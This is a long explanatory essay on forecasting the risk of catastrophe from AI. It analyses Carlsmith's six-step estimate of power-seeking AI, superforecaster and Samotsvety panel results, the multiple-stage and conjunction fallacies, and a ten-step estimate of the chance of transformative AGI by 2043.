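|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe ones much harder | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar failures | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Humanity disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

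The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps, and thought it twice as likely that all three would hold. After the fourth step, the running products are close again, at 14% for Carlsmith and 10% for the superforecasters. Nearly all the disagreement about the total comes from the last two steps, which ask whether AI power-seeking that had already done a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower everyone, and whether that would be a catastrophe. The totals alone, 5% for Carlsmith and 1% for the superforecasters, could wrongly suggest that the superforecasters doubted the technology or thought that safety would be easy.

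The sixth step is partly a question about values. Someone who expects AI systems to create a good future could think that humanity had permanently lost power without losing anything of great importance. In 2022, nine of the superforecasters gave 95% or more on this step, eight gave 20% or less, and four were in between. When answers cluster at both ends, a few people can move the median a long way. It was 76.5% in 2022 and 40% in 2023. Replacing the 2023 median for this step with Carlsmith's 95%, while keeping the other five medians, would raise the product from 0.2% to 0.5%.

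### Whether the three totals can all be right

The forecasters also gave a 40% chance that AGI would exist by 2070, and a 6% chance that, if it did, loss of control of AGI would drive humanity extinct or drastically curtail its potential by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%. The chance of such a catastrophe by 2200 must be at least that, since AGI could also arrive after 2070 and cause one.

The extra 130 years can account for the difference between 2.4% and the 1% that the panel gave for a catastrophe by 2070. If the two questions were otherwise alike, 58% of the risk from AGI built by 2070 would have to fall after 2070. This is plausible because the panel gave AGI only a 12% chance by 2043, so in 70% of the futures where it exists by 2070, it arrived within the previous 27 years.

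The milestones differ too. An 80% chance of APS systems by 2070 can be consistent with a 40% chance of AGI by the same date, because an APS system needs to beat the best humans at only some important tasks. The APS estimate is also about whether such systems can be built at an acceptable cost, while the AGI estimate is about whether AGI exists. These differences allow for a gap between the estimates, but we can't tell from them whether it should be as large as 40 points.

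The definition of catastrophe may matter more. A forecaster who doubts that disempowerment is an existential catastrophe in Carlsmith's sense might still agree that it would "drastically curtail" humanity's potential. For that person, the running product after five steps, 0.5%, is the right number to compare with the 2.4%.

A few assumptions bring the totals close together. If half of the 2.4% falls after 2070, 1.2% is left for the period before then. If forecasters counted disempowerment itself as the catastrophe when they answered the AGI questions, the chain gives 0.52%. If the six steps also cover only half of the risk, the most pessimistic share that Carlsmith mentioned, that total doubles to 1.04%. The panel didn't endorse any of these assumptions, so its forecasts may still be inconsistent, but the twelvefold difference between 0.2% and 2.4% isn't enough to show that they are.

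The 0.2% is also weak because it is a product of medians. The individual answers Good Judgment published for September 2022 show how far off such a product can be. The medians for the six steps that year were 67.5%, 85%, 50%, 30%, 13.5% and 76.5%, which multiply to 0.9%, but the median overall figure was 0.3%. In 2023, the chain gave the lower number instead.

In 2022, 18 forecasters also gave a single number for the overall risk. Multiplying each person's step-by-step answers before taking the median gives about 0.2%, close to the median of their overall figures, which is 0.25% before rounding. Almost all of the apparent gap between chain and direct answers in 2022 came from the order of the calculation.

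Multiplying the medians gave too high a number because many forecasters gave one very low answer, and the step where they gave it varied from person to person. One AI expert gave 0.001% for trillion-dollar failures. A non-expert gave 5% for APS systems being feasible, and another gave 1% for disempowerment. Each of these answers lowers that person's total but has little effect on the median for that step.

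Only the medians are available for May 2023, so this calculation can't be repeated for individuals. The gap between 0.2% and 1% may be just as artificial as the one in 2022, or forecasters may have started giving overall figures that differed from their own products. The spreadsheet also lacks the individual answers to the AGI questions, so the 2.4% can't be tested for coherence.

### Most direct answers were not direct

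In 2022, all but one of the forecasters answered all six steps, and everyone was also asked for an overall figure. For most of them, the overall figure is just the product of their six answers. Of the 17 forecasters whose answers allow a clear comparison, 13 gave a total that matches their product apart from small rounding differences. One of those totals was 0.000002%, which nobody is likely to have reached by intuition. These 13 people didn't judge the whole event separately, so their matching figures can't show that the two methods produce the same estimate.

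The other four gave totals that differ from their products:

| Forecaster | Product of the six answers | Stated overall figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI Expert #4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI Expert #9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Non-expert #1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert #6 | 16% | 12% |

(Four more don't fit either group. One gave two sets of forecasts, which the spreadsheet averages, one skipped a step, one wrote "Less than 1%" and one wrote "20% or around 0%".)

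In its questionnaire, Good Judgment explained the worry that a long chain pushes estimates down, which Nate Soares and others had raised about Carlsmith's report. It then asked forecasters whether their product differed much from the probability they would have given for the whole event, and in which direction. The spreadsheet doesn't list the replies, but the four mismatches give some idea of what might have happened.

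AI Expert #9 answered 90%, 80%, 95%, 40%, 15% and 10%. The running product is 68% after three steps, 27% after four, 4.1% after five and 0.4% after all six. The expert's stated total of 15% is well above the product after five steps, so doubts about the sixth, whether disempowerment is a catastrophe, can't explain the mismatch. If all the extra risk came from outside Carlsmith's six steps, those steps would account for less than 3% of the stated total.

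More likely, the forecaster lost track of the conditions. The stated total is the same as the answer to step 5, as is AI Expert #4's total of 5%. If both read that step as asking for the overall chance that AI disempowers humanity by 2070, their totals reflect their views better than the products of their step-by-step answers do. For AI Expert #9, a 15% overall chance of disempowerment and a 27% chance of reaching step 4 imply a conditional answer of 55% at step 5, not 15%.

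AI Expert #4's other answers fit this reading well. They were 67.5%, 72%, 70%, 7%, 5% and 6%, and the last three look like repeated estimates of one small overall risk. Suppose this person put the unconditional chance of trillion-dollar failures at 7% and of disempowerment at 5%. The first three answers multiply to 34%, so step 4 should have been 7/34, or about 21%, and step 5 should have been 5/7, or about 71%. The first five steps would then multiply to 5%. The answers as written multiply to 0.1% after five steps and 0.007% after the sixth.

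The matching numbers could still be a coincidence. Both forecasters may have understood the conditions, disliked the result of the multiplication, and written down a total they found more believable.

Non-expert #1 gave a total of 5%, against a product of 2.8%. This would be coherent if 44% of the risk lay outside the six steps, and Carlsmith allowed for about that much. Non-expert #6 gave a total of 12%, against a product of 16%, which is incoherent because the product is a lower bound on the total. The difference may reflect one late revision, since changing this person's answer for disempowerment from 20% to 15% makes the product 12%. This forecaster had also given 100% for both step 3 and step 4, and may have lowered the total to allow for being too sure.

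Among the 18 people who gave a single overall number, these mismatches hardly affect the median, but the mean of their stated totals is 2.6% and the mean of their products is 1.6%. Without the two AI experts, the mean of the products would be higher than the mean of the stated totals.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy and was not on Good Judgment's panel, had the largest gap in percentage points. His six answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He was one of the reviewers who complained about multiplying the answers. His gap is proportionally much smaller than the AI experts' because six high probabilities still have a fairly high product.

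### Samotsvety's forecasts

Samotsvety's 2022 forecasts allow a similar check on a group that was much more worried. Most of its members had at least skimmed Carlsmith's report and discussed it over several weekly meetings. Eleven members answered, and the group also published separate results for the five who hadn't been closely involved in effective altruism before joining. It dropped the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging each set.

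| Question | All eleven | The five |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070 | 38% | 23% |
| Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | 25% | 14% |

The group didn't publish a forecast for AGI by 2070, but a straight line between its forecasts for two other dates gives 52% for all eleven. Multiplying that by 38% gives about a 20% chance of catastrophe from AGI built by 2070. The stated chance of takeover by 2100 is 25%, which leaves about 5 points for AGI built between 2070 and 2100. AGI has a 21% chance of arriving in that period, so the risk if it does would be 25%. It makes sense for this to be lower than 38%, because a takeover would have less time to happen before 2100.

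The same calculation for the five gives an implied total of 12%, close to their stated 14%, and a 9% risk if AGI arrives between 2070 and 2100. Both sets of forecasts look coherent, at least to the accuracy of a straight-line approximation.

They look less so if the differences between the questions were large. The conditional question covered every kind of existential catastrophe from AI, including misuse, and set no deadline. Suppose a quarter of the eleven forecasters' 38% was for misuse or for events after 2100. AGI built by 2070 would then contribute only 15 points to the takeover forecast, and the risk from AGI built later would have to be 48% to make up the rest. A risk that high is hard to explain when later AGI would have less time to take over before 2100, unless takeover by systems short of AGI accounts for some of the difference.

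The mismatch is larger for one pair of answers. At least one member put transformative AI by 2100 at 99.5%, but nobody put AGI by 2100 above 80%. Only the first question assumed that no catastrophe came earlier. If the same person answered both and treated the milestones as equivalent, their answers imply at least a 19% chance of a catastrophe that stops AI development first. The person more likely thought of AGI as the harder milestone, although the definition supplied with the question described a similar economic transformation.

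Samotsvety and the Good Judgment panel disagreed far more about whether AGI would lead to catastrophe than about whether it would arrive by 2070. Samotsvety put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 52%, and the panel put it at 40%. For catastrophe given AGI by 2070, Samotsvety gave 38% and the panel gave 6%. If Samotsvety had accepted the panel's 6%, its implied overall chance of catastrophe would have fallen from 20% to about 3%. If it had instead accepted only the panel's 40% for AGI, the overall chance would have been 15%. Misuse, the lack of a deadline and Samotsvety's closer connection to people worried about AI explain some of the gap between 38% and 6%. But even the five Samotsvety members with weaker ties to that community gave 23%, nearly four times the panel's answer.

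## The objection that long chains give numbers that are too low

The worry that a long chain of steps pushes estimates down, which Good Judgment passed on to its forecasters, goes back to an argument about an election. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for US president, from an opening "free-for-all" to an "endgame" at the party convention. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each stage. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%, or about 2%.

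By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, put the chance at about 75%. Yudkowsky used the case to describe what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get a small number. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later said "we basically got the Republican race wrong", as quoted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*.

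The case is weaker evidence than it looks. Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Silver's 25% was also an average over every way Trump could have passed four stages, from landslides to narrow wins, while traders in the markets knew how he had actually passed them. Even if 25% was the right average, the market price could have reached 75% in up to a third of those cases.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, made this objection to Carlsmith's six-step estimate of AI catastrophe in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argued that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith had used both lengths, and his 5% estimate lies between these figures. Soares feared that the 5% mostly reflected the method. Soares's own answers to the three-step version gave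 77%.

The term "multiple-stage fallacy" covers several mistakes. People may avoid extreme probabilities, adjust their later estimates too little when they assume the earlier steps have happened, call a step necessary when it isn't, or list more steps than the event needs. Some of these mistakes can also make the final estimate too high.

### Numbers pulled towards the middle

If six steps are each 90% likely given the ones before, the chance of all six is 53%. Suppose a forecaster's answers drift towards 50% by a fixed rule:

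stated = 0.8 × true + 0.1

She then says 82% at each step, so her chain comes to 30%. If she had judged the whole event directly, the same rule would have given 52.5%, which is almost exactly right. Each answer in the chain is eight percentage points too low, and multiplying the six answers compounds the error.

The number of steps matters a great deal here. The next table splits the same 53% event into different numbers of equally likely steps.

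| Steps | True chance of each | Stated chance of each | Total from the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| 3 | 81% | 75% | 42% |
| 6 | 90% | 82% | 30% |
| 12 | 95% | 86% | 16% |
| 24 | 97% | 88% | 5% |

The forecaster is equally honest in every row, and every list of steps is accurate. Under this rule she never gives any step a probability above 90%, so a long enough list will bring her estimate for any event close to zero.

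A rule of this shape also follows from a theory of how people judge probability. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, suppose that people estimate an event's probability by counting remembered cases in which it happened, and that they misread each memory with some small probability d. A case where the event happened sometimes counts as one where it didn't, and the reverse. For a true probability P, the average estimate is then

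P + d − 2dP

With d at 0.1, this is 0.8P + 0.1, the rule in the example. The errors are random, but they don't cancel, because a common event has more real cases to miss than false ones to add, and the reverse is true of a rare event. People therefore underestimate common events and overestimate rare ones. Psychologists had already found that people's estimates stay away from both ends of the scale, a pattern known as conservatism.

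The pull toward 50% therefore raises any lower answer. If three steps each have a 1% chance, the true chance of all three is one in a million. The forecaster answers 10.8% for each step, and multiplying her answers gives 0.13%, more than a thousand times too high. Her direct estimate would be 10%, which is much further off.

Most estimates of AI catastrophe are closer to this case than to the first example. The next table also has six equally likely steps but varies the true total.

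| True total | Chain of six steps | Direct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 30% | 53% |
| 20% | 13% | 26% |
| 5% | 4.0% | 14% |
| 1.6% | 1.6% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 10% |

For a risk of about 20%, the two methods are off by similar amounts. For smaller risks, the chain is closer. At 5%, the chain is too low by a fifth, while the direct answer is almost three times too high. So if someone's chain gives a lower number than their direct answer, the gap alone doesn't show that the chain is wrong.

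The rule can also be applied in reverse to Carlsmith's answers. His 65%, 80%, 40%, 65% and 40% become 69%, 88%, 38%, 69% and 38%. His 95% for the last step is higher than the rule could produce on average, so it is capped at 100%. These corrections raise his total only from 5.1% to 5.8%, because undoing the pull lowers the two answers that were below 50% while it raises the others. If Carlsmith's total is far too low, reluctance to use extreme numbers probably isn't the main reason.

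This argument depends on a simple rule that may not suit experienced forecasters. Under the rule, nobody's average answer falls below 10%, yet the superforecasters put extinction from AI at 0.38%. Costello and Watts also say their model covers only simple probabilities, not the conditional ones a chain needs.

### Learning too little from the earlier steps

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated about each step taken alone and still get the probability of the whole chain wrong by multiplying her estimates. Suppose some hidden factor makes all six steps 90% likely or all six 30% likely, and she thinks the two cases equally probable. Each step then has a 60% chance, and multiplying six of those gives 4.7%. The correct probability of all six steps happening is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.3⁶, which is 26.6%.

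The chain rule isn't to blame. She should have noticed that each success makes the favourable case more likely, and raised her later answers:

| Step | Chance taken alone | Chance given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 75% |
| 3 | 60% | 84% |
| 4 | 60% | 88% |
| 5 | 60% | 89% |
| 6 | 60% | 90% |

The numbers in the right-hand column multiply to 26.6%. A forecaster who knows she should adjust, but adjusts only half as much as needed at each step, gets 12%.

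Yudkowsky thinks even people who understand conditional probability often adjust too little in this way. He suspected that Silver had judged the later contests using his original picture of Trump, instead of imagining a candidate who had just won the early ones. The stages were also directly causally linked. Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* explains that once Trump had lasted until January 2016, the party's nomination rules favoured him.

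The programmer Jeff Kaufman ran into the same difficulty with cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that somebody can revive them later. He had multiplied the probabilities of a long list of things that would have to go right, and Yudkowsky called the result "ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman's reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), points out that he did condition each answer on the earlier ones. For instance, he gave a low probability to a simulated brain being too expensive to run, because a society that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. But he agreed that it is hard to absorb a string of imagined surprises, and that this is a reason to take such estimates less seriously. A reader suggested he might have missed that if everything on the list went well, the most likely explanation would be that cryonics had become big and successful, which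 would make nearly every later failure less likely.

Soares argues that if the first few steps on someone's list happen, this shows that the thinking behind the list was at least partly right, so the probabilities of the later steps should become extreme. Carlsmith agreed. When asked what the common factor might be, he suggested a fast and concentrated jump in AI capabilities, general incompetence by governments and companies, or that "Eliezer is right about stuff". But he doubted that the underlying facts were closely linked, since how hard it is to make AI safe seems to have little to do with when AI arrives or how well people respond.

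Carlsmith was sympathetic to Soares's argument about one pair of steps. Soares thinks few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so a failure of the first kind would usually turn into one of the second. Carlsmith said he had been considering a change to his fifth premise, that humanity would lose power after such a failure. Raising its probability from 40% to 80% would take his total from 5.1% to 10.3%. A year later he revised his total to more than 10%, which is consistent with such a change, though he didn't say why he had changed it.

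Earlier steps can also make later ones less likely, and an estimate that ignores this will be too high. In Carlsmith's sequence, a trillion-dollar disaster might frighten governments into shutting down dangerous systems. He told Soares that an AI that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people could well lead to research bans and intense international co-operation. If two steps each have a 50% chance overall, but the second has only a 30% chance once the first has happened, the chance of both is 15%. Multiplying the overall chances gives 25%.

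Yudkowsky offered no experiment showing that people adjust less to an imagined event than to a real one. If anything, the epidemic forecasts described earlier suggest the opposite. Experts predicted a fivefold rise if AI matched the best virologists, but that rise didn't appear in a later panel's answers once AI had done so. The two panels had different members, so this is only a hint that imagined evidence doesn't always move people too little.

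Carlsmith's remedy is to ask about the hidden factor directly, which requires someone to identify it first. In Silver's case, he would ask how likely it was that Trump was "a really effective campaigner", then estimate Trump's chances if he was and if he wasn't. In the invented example, a forecaster using this method would give the two cases 50% each, calculate 53% for one and 0.07% for the other, and reach 26.6% without having to adjust six answers in her head.

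### Steps that may not be necessary

Trump won enough delegates in the fifth of Silver's stages to avoid the sixth, a fight at the convention. Removing the sixth stage raises the overall probability from 1.6% to 3.1%. Yudkowsky didn't think this error had mattered much to Silver's forecast, but he had often seen it elsewhere.

In Carlsmith's chain, the obvious candidate for a number that is too low is the 80% he gave the second step, that there would be "strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems". APS systems are a narrower category than agentic AI, which is AI that pursues goals by making and carrying out plans, because they must also be advanced and strategically aware. A critic in a later online argument described the step as an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI, an estimate that would look absurd now, but accepted the correction.

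The participants then debated whether 80% was too low even for the claim Carlsmith made. One wanted to bet that it was, and proposed that spending more than a billion dollars a year towards such systems should count as a strong incentive. The person who had corrected the misquotation gave 90%, and on reflection perhaps 95%. Their remaining doubt was that, by the time anyone can build an APS system, some other kind of AI that falls just outside the definition might do the work better.

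This has little effect on Carlsmith's total. Raising the second step to 100%, with the other answers unchanged, increases the total from 5.1% to 6.4%. The same participant also made the more serious complaint that AI could take over without strong incentives to build APS systems, in which case the step shouldn't be a requirement. Soares, too, expected some catastrophes to fail to meet one of Carlsmith's conditions in an odd way, most likely because somebody deployed an unsafe system by accident.

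Carlsmith thought that catastrophes outside his six steps made up at most half of the risk, so on his view including them would at most roughly double his estimate. The underestimate can be much larger in a chain whose steps are partly substitutes for each other.

### Choosing how many steps to list

Yudkowsky notes that a sceptic who wants a small number can keep adding steps. Kaufman denied doing this in his model of cryonics. He had wanted cryonics to work, and before building the model he had set the probability at which he would sign up. But he admitted that his first version contained several separate categories for "other" failures, which together had a 75% chance of preventing revival. These extra categories lowered the total whether or not he was biased, and he later reduced them.

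Carlsmith's six-step and three-step versions allow a rough test of whether the number of steps was driving his answer. If he had been playing safe by answering near 50% at every step, cutting the list to three steps should have raised his total towards 12.5%. Instead, the total fell slightly. But he was used to thinking in six steps and wanted his numbers to be consistent, so the result reflects his care with arithmetic more than his instincts.

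Soares tried the reverse, going from three steps to six. His three-step answers of 85%, 95% and 95% had given 77%, and he guessed that six steps would lead him to a lower number. He then wrote down 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. The total fell as he predicted, even though he was watching for the effect. But he was only one person, answering quickly, and he expected the total to fall.

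Carlsmith's main reply was that some events do require many things to happen. His example was being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you have won the lottery. Anyone estimating the probability of that event should split it into parts, and multiplying their probabilities correctly gives a small number. He wrote that an argument has a "true conjunctiveness", meaning the number of separate things that must be true for it to hold. The skill, he said, is to list only those things. He thought his three-step version of the argument for AI catastrophe was close to the minimum, since reasonable people can doubt each step for different reasons.

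In the discussion under his draft report, he added that refusing to split a claim into steps can hide how much has to be true for it to hold. A person who gives 60% to "AI will destroy us" may never have asked whether she is at least 60% sure that the required kind of AI will exist in time. If she is only 50% sure of that and agrees that the catastrophe requires it, she can't consistently give the catastrophe 60%.

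Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, which states the criticism more fully, describes the fallacy as "purported" but quotes Yudkowsky's view that multiplying stages is "a doomed methodology". Kaufman thought two examples were too few to support that view. He pointed out that businesses routinely estimate the share of website visitors who will buy something by multiplying the rates for each stage, and do much better than by guessing the final rate. This is a fair reply to the claim that multiplication is hopeless, but a business can measure each of those rates, and nobody can do that for the steps towards an AI catastrophe.

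### The same mistake in the other direction

Carlsmith tried to check for bias by restating his argument as a case for survival. Soares objected that this changed nothing, because in the restated version humanity survives if any one step fails. A person who gives 50% at every step gets an 87.5% chance of survival with three steps and 98% with six. The original version gives a low chance of catastrophe for the same reason.

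Soares offered a different kind of argument, in which humanity survives only if everything goes right. To reach 2070 alive, humanity must have at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem must be fairly easy, and researchers must be competent and alert to the danger. Someone who gives these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which sound modest, ends up with only a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said these weren't his own figures. He wanted to show that a person can reach a high or a low risk by choosing whether catastrophe or survival requires every condition to hold, and that an honest forecaster has to reconcile the two results.

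Carlsmith found the example helpful but didn't accept that all three things were needed. People might survive a shorter wait, or a mediocre research community might manage an easy problem. If humanity has a 40% chance of surviving when at least one of the three is missing, and is certain to survive if all three hold, its overall chance of survival is 22.5% + (77.5% × 40%), or 53.5%. A chain of requirements for survival can therefore overstate the risk through the same mistake that makes a chain of steps to catastrophe understate it.

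Soares eventually agreed that some arguments need everything to go right and others need only one thing to go right. He still thought that the argument for survival was the first kind, and that Carlsmith had treated it as the second. They disagree about whether AI is safe by default. Someone who thinks it is, and that disaster would take a series of failures, will find Carlsmith's list natural, while someone who thinks disaster is the default will prefer Soares's.

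Adding up separate routes to disaster can make the total too high. Suppose there are five routes that can't happen together, each with a true chance of 2%, for a total of 10%. With the pull towards the middle used above, a forecaster puts each at 11.6%, and they add up to 58%. If she judged the total directly, she would say 18%. Costello and Watts show that in their model the sum for n such routes exceeds the direct answer by (n − 1) × d on average, which here is 40 percentage points. An analyst can therefore raise the total by listing more ways for AI to go wrong, as easily as a sceptic can lower it by listing more hurdles.

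### Ten steps to transformative AGI

The longest well-known chain in this field is about the arrival of AGI, not catastrophe. It appears in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders entered in Open Philanthropy's essay contest. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with a strong record in forecasting competitions. They used the contest's demanding definition of AGI, AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and took that cost to be $25 an hour. Each probability in the chain assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

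| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't | 90% | 0.7% |
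| Wars don't | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% | 0.4% |

The contest's judges had put the probability of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. To reach even 10% with ten steps, the probabilities of the steps have to average 79%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that any framework with ten multiplied probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they responded to two of the criticisms in advance.

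They said that conditioning on earlier steps made many of their answers different from what they would have given for the same step taken alone. They assumed that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today's world does, and would already have very cheap and efficient chips. They also assumed that it would face more danger from war, regulation and engineered pandemics, so some of the conditions lowered the later answers. They said they had allowed for alternative routes by keeping the steps general enough to cover different kinds of AI, though they did assume that the AI would run on silicon chips made in expensive factories.

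Critics in the online discussion focused on that second defence. Better algorithms need less computing power, so progress at the first step can make up for a failure at the third or the fifth. One critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above its average by calculating the chance that each of the five is above its own. The right answer for symmetrical quantities is 50%, but the method gives 1 in 32, or about 3%. The authors replied that they had allowed for a wide range of computing needs when they estimated the cost of running AGI.

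That estimate was based on how much computation a human brain does. The critic thought it was far too high because AI systems already matched people at many visual tasks with a small fraction of the computing power it implied. The authors said they could easily be persuaded to go somewhat lower. Cutting the estimate to a tenth or a hundredth would raise the 16% by 10 to 20 percentage points. Even at 36%, the final probability would be only 0.9%, because it is still multiplied by nine other numbers.

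The critic also couldn't tell what some of the probabilities referred to, so he declined to supply ten of his own. For example, a war might delay AGI, but not past 2043. The authors explained that the 70% was the chance of avoiding a war severe enough to delay AGI past 2043, not the chance of avoiding war altogether. This makes the step legitimate, but the probability then depends on how long before 2043 AGI would otherwise arrive. If AGI would otherwise be ready by 2030, even a ten-year delay wouldn't push it past 2043.

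By late 2026 the evidence was most relevant to the early steps, since METR's estimates suggested that AI was already speeding up its own development. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had accepted that progress could speed up enormously if AI could do AI research more cheaply than people. Such AI would improve the chances of finding the algorithms, speeding up learning and lowering running costs, so it is a good candidate for the hidden factor in the worked example.

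The later steps are harder to judge. METR's evidence is about AI research and bears only indirectly on robots or the supply of chips and power. The authors expected skills that need slow or expensive real-world feedback to take longer, which resembles Tadepalli's argument about bottlenecks outside AI research. No regulation, war, pandemic or depression has stopped AI progress in the three and a half years since they wrote. But if the risk of derailment was spread evenly over their 20 years, this raises the combined probability of the last five steps only from 38% to 45%, and the total from 0.40% to 0.47%.

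How far the total should move depends on how many steps the news affects. These revisions are invented, and leave the last five steps at the authors' original figures:

| Revised answers | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Algorithms and learning at 95% | 1.5% |
| Algorithms, learning and running costs at 95% | 8.9% |
| The same, with robots and chip production at 90% | 26% |

A reader who is now nearly certain that the algorithm and learning steps will succeed, but treats the other steps as unrelated, would still put the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 below 2%. Another reader, who thinks that AI good enough to pass those two steps would also design cheaper chips and better robots, could reach 26%. Their estimates could differ by a factor of 17 even if they agree about everything that has happened since 2023, because they disagree about how much success at one step makes the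 next easier.

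## Why naming details or separate routes raises estimates

Yudkowsky argued that long chains make estimates too low, but he has also warned about stories that make them too high. His essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes a July 1982 experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul.

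One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The average was 0.14% for the group that read only about the suspension, and 0.47% for the group that also read about Poland. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few high answers.)

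Any year with both an invasion and a suspension is also a year with a suspension, so the longer description can't be more likely. Tversky and Kahneman used the term "conjunction fallacy" for the mistake of judging a combination of events more likely than one of the events in it. The forecasters also gave a higher probability to a 30% fall in American oil consumption when the question mentioned a dramatic rise in oil prices (0.36%, compared with 0.22% without it). In a similar study, 245 students gave a probability of 2.2% to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% to an equally deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California.

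In all three pairs the added detail supplies a cause. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a man chosen at random from a health survey, 58% thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the question was about one man's heart attack and another man's age, only 29% made the equivalent mistake. The AI researchers gave a higher probability of extinction when the question named loss of control, perhaps because it too supplied a cause.

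### Whether people misread the question

Someone who sees "a suspension" listed beside "an invasion and a suspension" might reasonably take the first to mean a suspension without an invasion. That can't explain the Istanbul result, because each forecaster saw only one version. But this design also means that no individual forecaster gave contradictory estimates.

A forecaster who hadn't thought of Poland could have learned something from the question that mentioned it. If an invasion was a plausible route to a suspension, the people who read about it had good reason to give a higher number than the people who didn't. On that view, 0.14% was too low because the forecasters who gave it hadn't considered an invasion. The experiment shows that at least one of the two averages is wrong, but it doesn't show which.

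People may instead have heard a conditional question, about the chance of a suspension if the Soviet Union invaded. Tversky and Kahneman checked this with the health survey. They asked 147 students what percentage of the men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five per cent gave a higher number for the combination, and these students' estimates of it averaged 45%. Other students were asked the conditional question, what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, and their estimates averaged 59%. The students who made the mistake were therefore not all answering the conditional question, though some may have been.

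The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, the best-known critic of this research, argued that many such biases disappear when people think about how often something happens instead of how probable it is. Collins goes through the dispute point by point in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman's own data partly support him. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, the error rate dropped from 65% to 25%. When they also had students first estimate how many of the men were over 55, it dropped to 11%.

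Misreading "probability" can't fully explain the error, though. Tversky and Kahneman also let students bet on 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Each student chose a sequence of colors and won $25 if it came up. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with a green in front. The longer sequence can't come up without the shorter one, yet about two-thirds of the students bet on the longer. In 2001 Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, a colleague of Gigerenzer's, tested the frequency argument together, and the error still appeared in some of their frequency questions.

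Counting cases therefore reduces the error but doesn't reliably remove it. It gives little help to forecasters of AI catastrophe, who usually have to give percentages and can't picture 100 past centuries and count the disasters.

### Stories judged whole and chains multiplied out

Yudkowsky's two warnings are compatible because they are about different procedures. An extra detail can raise an estimate when people read a short story and give one number for all of it, as they did in Istanbul. A chain with six detailed steps need not give a number that is too high, because people estimate each step separately and the numbers are multiplied, so every added step lowers the total.

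Tversky and Kahneman thought people found it easier to judge how likely an effect was given its cause than how likely both were together. Suppose a forecaster gives an invasion a 2% chance, and a suspension a 15% chance if there is an invasion. The chance of both is then 0.3%. A forecaster who judges the story as a whole may start near 15%, because the suspension seems a natural result of the invasion, and adjust too little for how unlikely the invasion is. Multiplying the two probabilities forces her to account for the 2%. But if she has set each probability too low, multiplying also compounds the error.

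The difference can be large. In Zhao and colleagues' online experiment, people's average estimate for two events together was about twice what multiplication gave.

The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel had found related mistakes in 1973, using bets with known chances. Her participants chose between bets like these:

| How to win | Chance |
|---|---|
| Draw red once from a bag that is half red | 50% |
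| Draw red seven times running from a bag that is 90% red, replacing the marble each time | 48% |
| Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red, replacing the marble each time | 52% |

Most people preferred the bet on drawing seven reds in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to the bet that needed only one red in seven tries, even though their chances of winning ran in the opposite order. The usual explanation is that people start from the chance of red on each of the seven draws, 90% or 10%, and adjust too little for the number of draws.

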